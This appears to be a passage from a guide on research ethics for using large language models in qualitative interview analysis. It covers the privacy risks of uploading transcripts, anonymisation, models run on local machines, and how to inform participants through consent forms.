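*Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* (2024) found that most policies on AI in research dealt with uploading sensitive information to cloud services or generating text for publications. There were no guidelines specific to qualitative work. Uploading is still the most immediate risk, because a single transcript can contain details about someone's health, family and employer.

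When the diabetes researchers looked for software, they found that many open-source tools sent data to commercial services that were not secure enough for medical interviews, and that commercial platforms were slow to get institutional approval. They used a secure Stanford system that gave them access to commercial models but limited each answer to 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), so the need for confidentiality also affected how they could run the analysis. Some researchers whom Kirsten and colleagues interviewed wanted offline models, which would keep the data on their own computers but might be weaker.

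People have to remove identifying details from transcripts before uploading them to a model, as Martinez Montes and colleagues recommend. That team anonymised its transcripts before analysis and also had the model flag sensitive passages. The flags can help researchers decide what to publish, but by then the company that runs the model has already received the text.

Removing names may not be enough to protect the people in the bereavement interviews. The date and cause of a death can identify a family in a small town, and participants also talk about children, siblings and doctors who never agreed to take part. If the researcher can't remove these details without losing the meaning, she should use a model on a computer that she or her university controls, or analyze the interviews without a model.

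Kirsten and colleagues say that participants should be informed when researchers use AI to analyse their data. "We may use software to analyse your interview" would be too vague, because people may reasonably care whether a company receives their words and whether a person will read them. The consent form for the bereavement study could say:

> We may use an AI language model on the university's own computers to search your interview for particular passages. We will not send your interview to an outside company. A researcher will read the whole interview and decide what it means for the study.

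Funders, ethics committees and data archives can set stricter conditions than journals, as the UK Data Service did for the Copilot test. If participants consented before the researcher thought of using a model, she should ask the ethics committee whether their consent covers this use, and search the interviews by hand if it doesn't.
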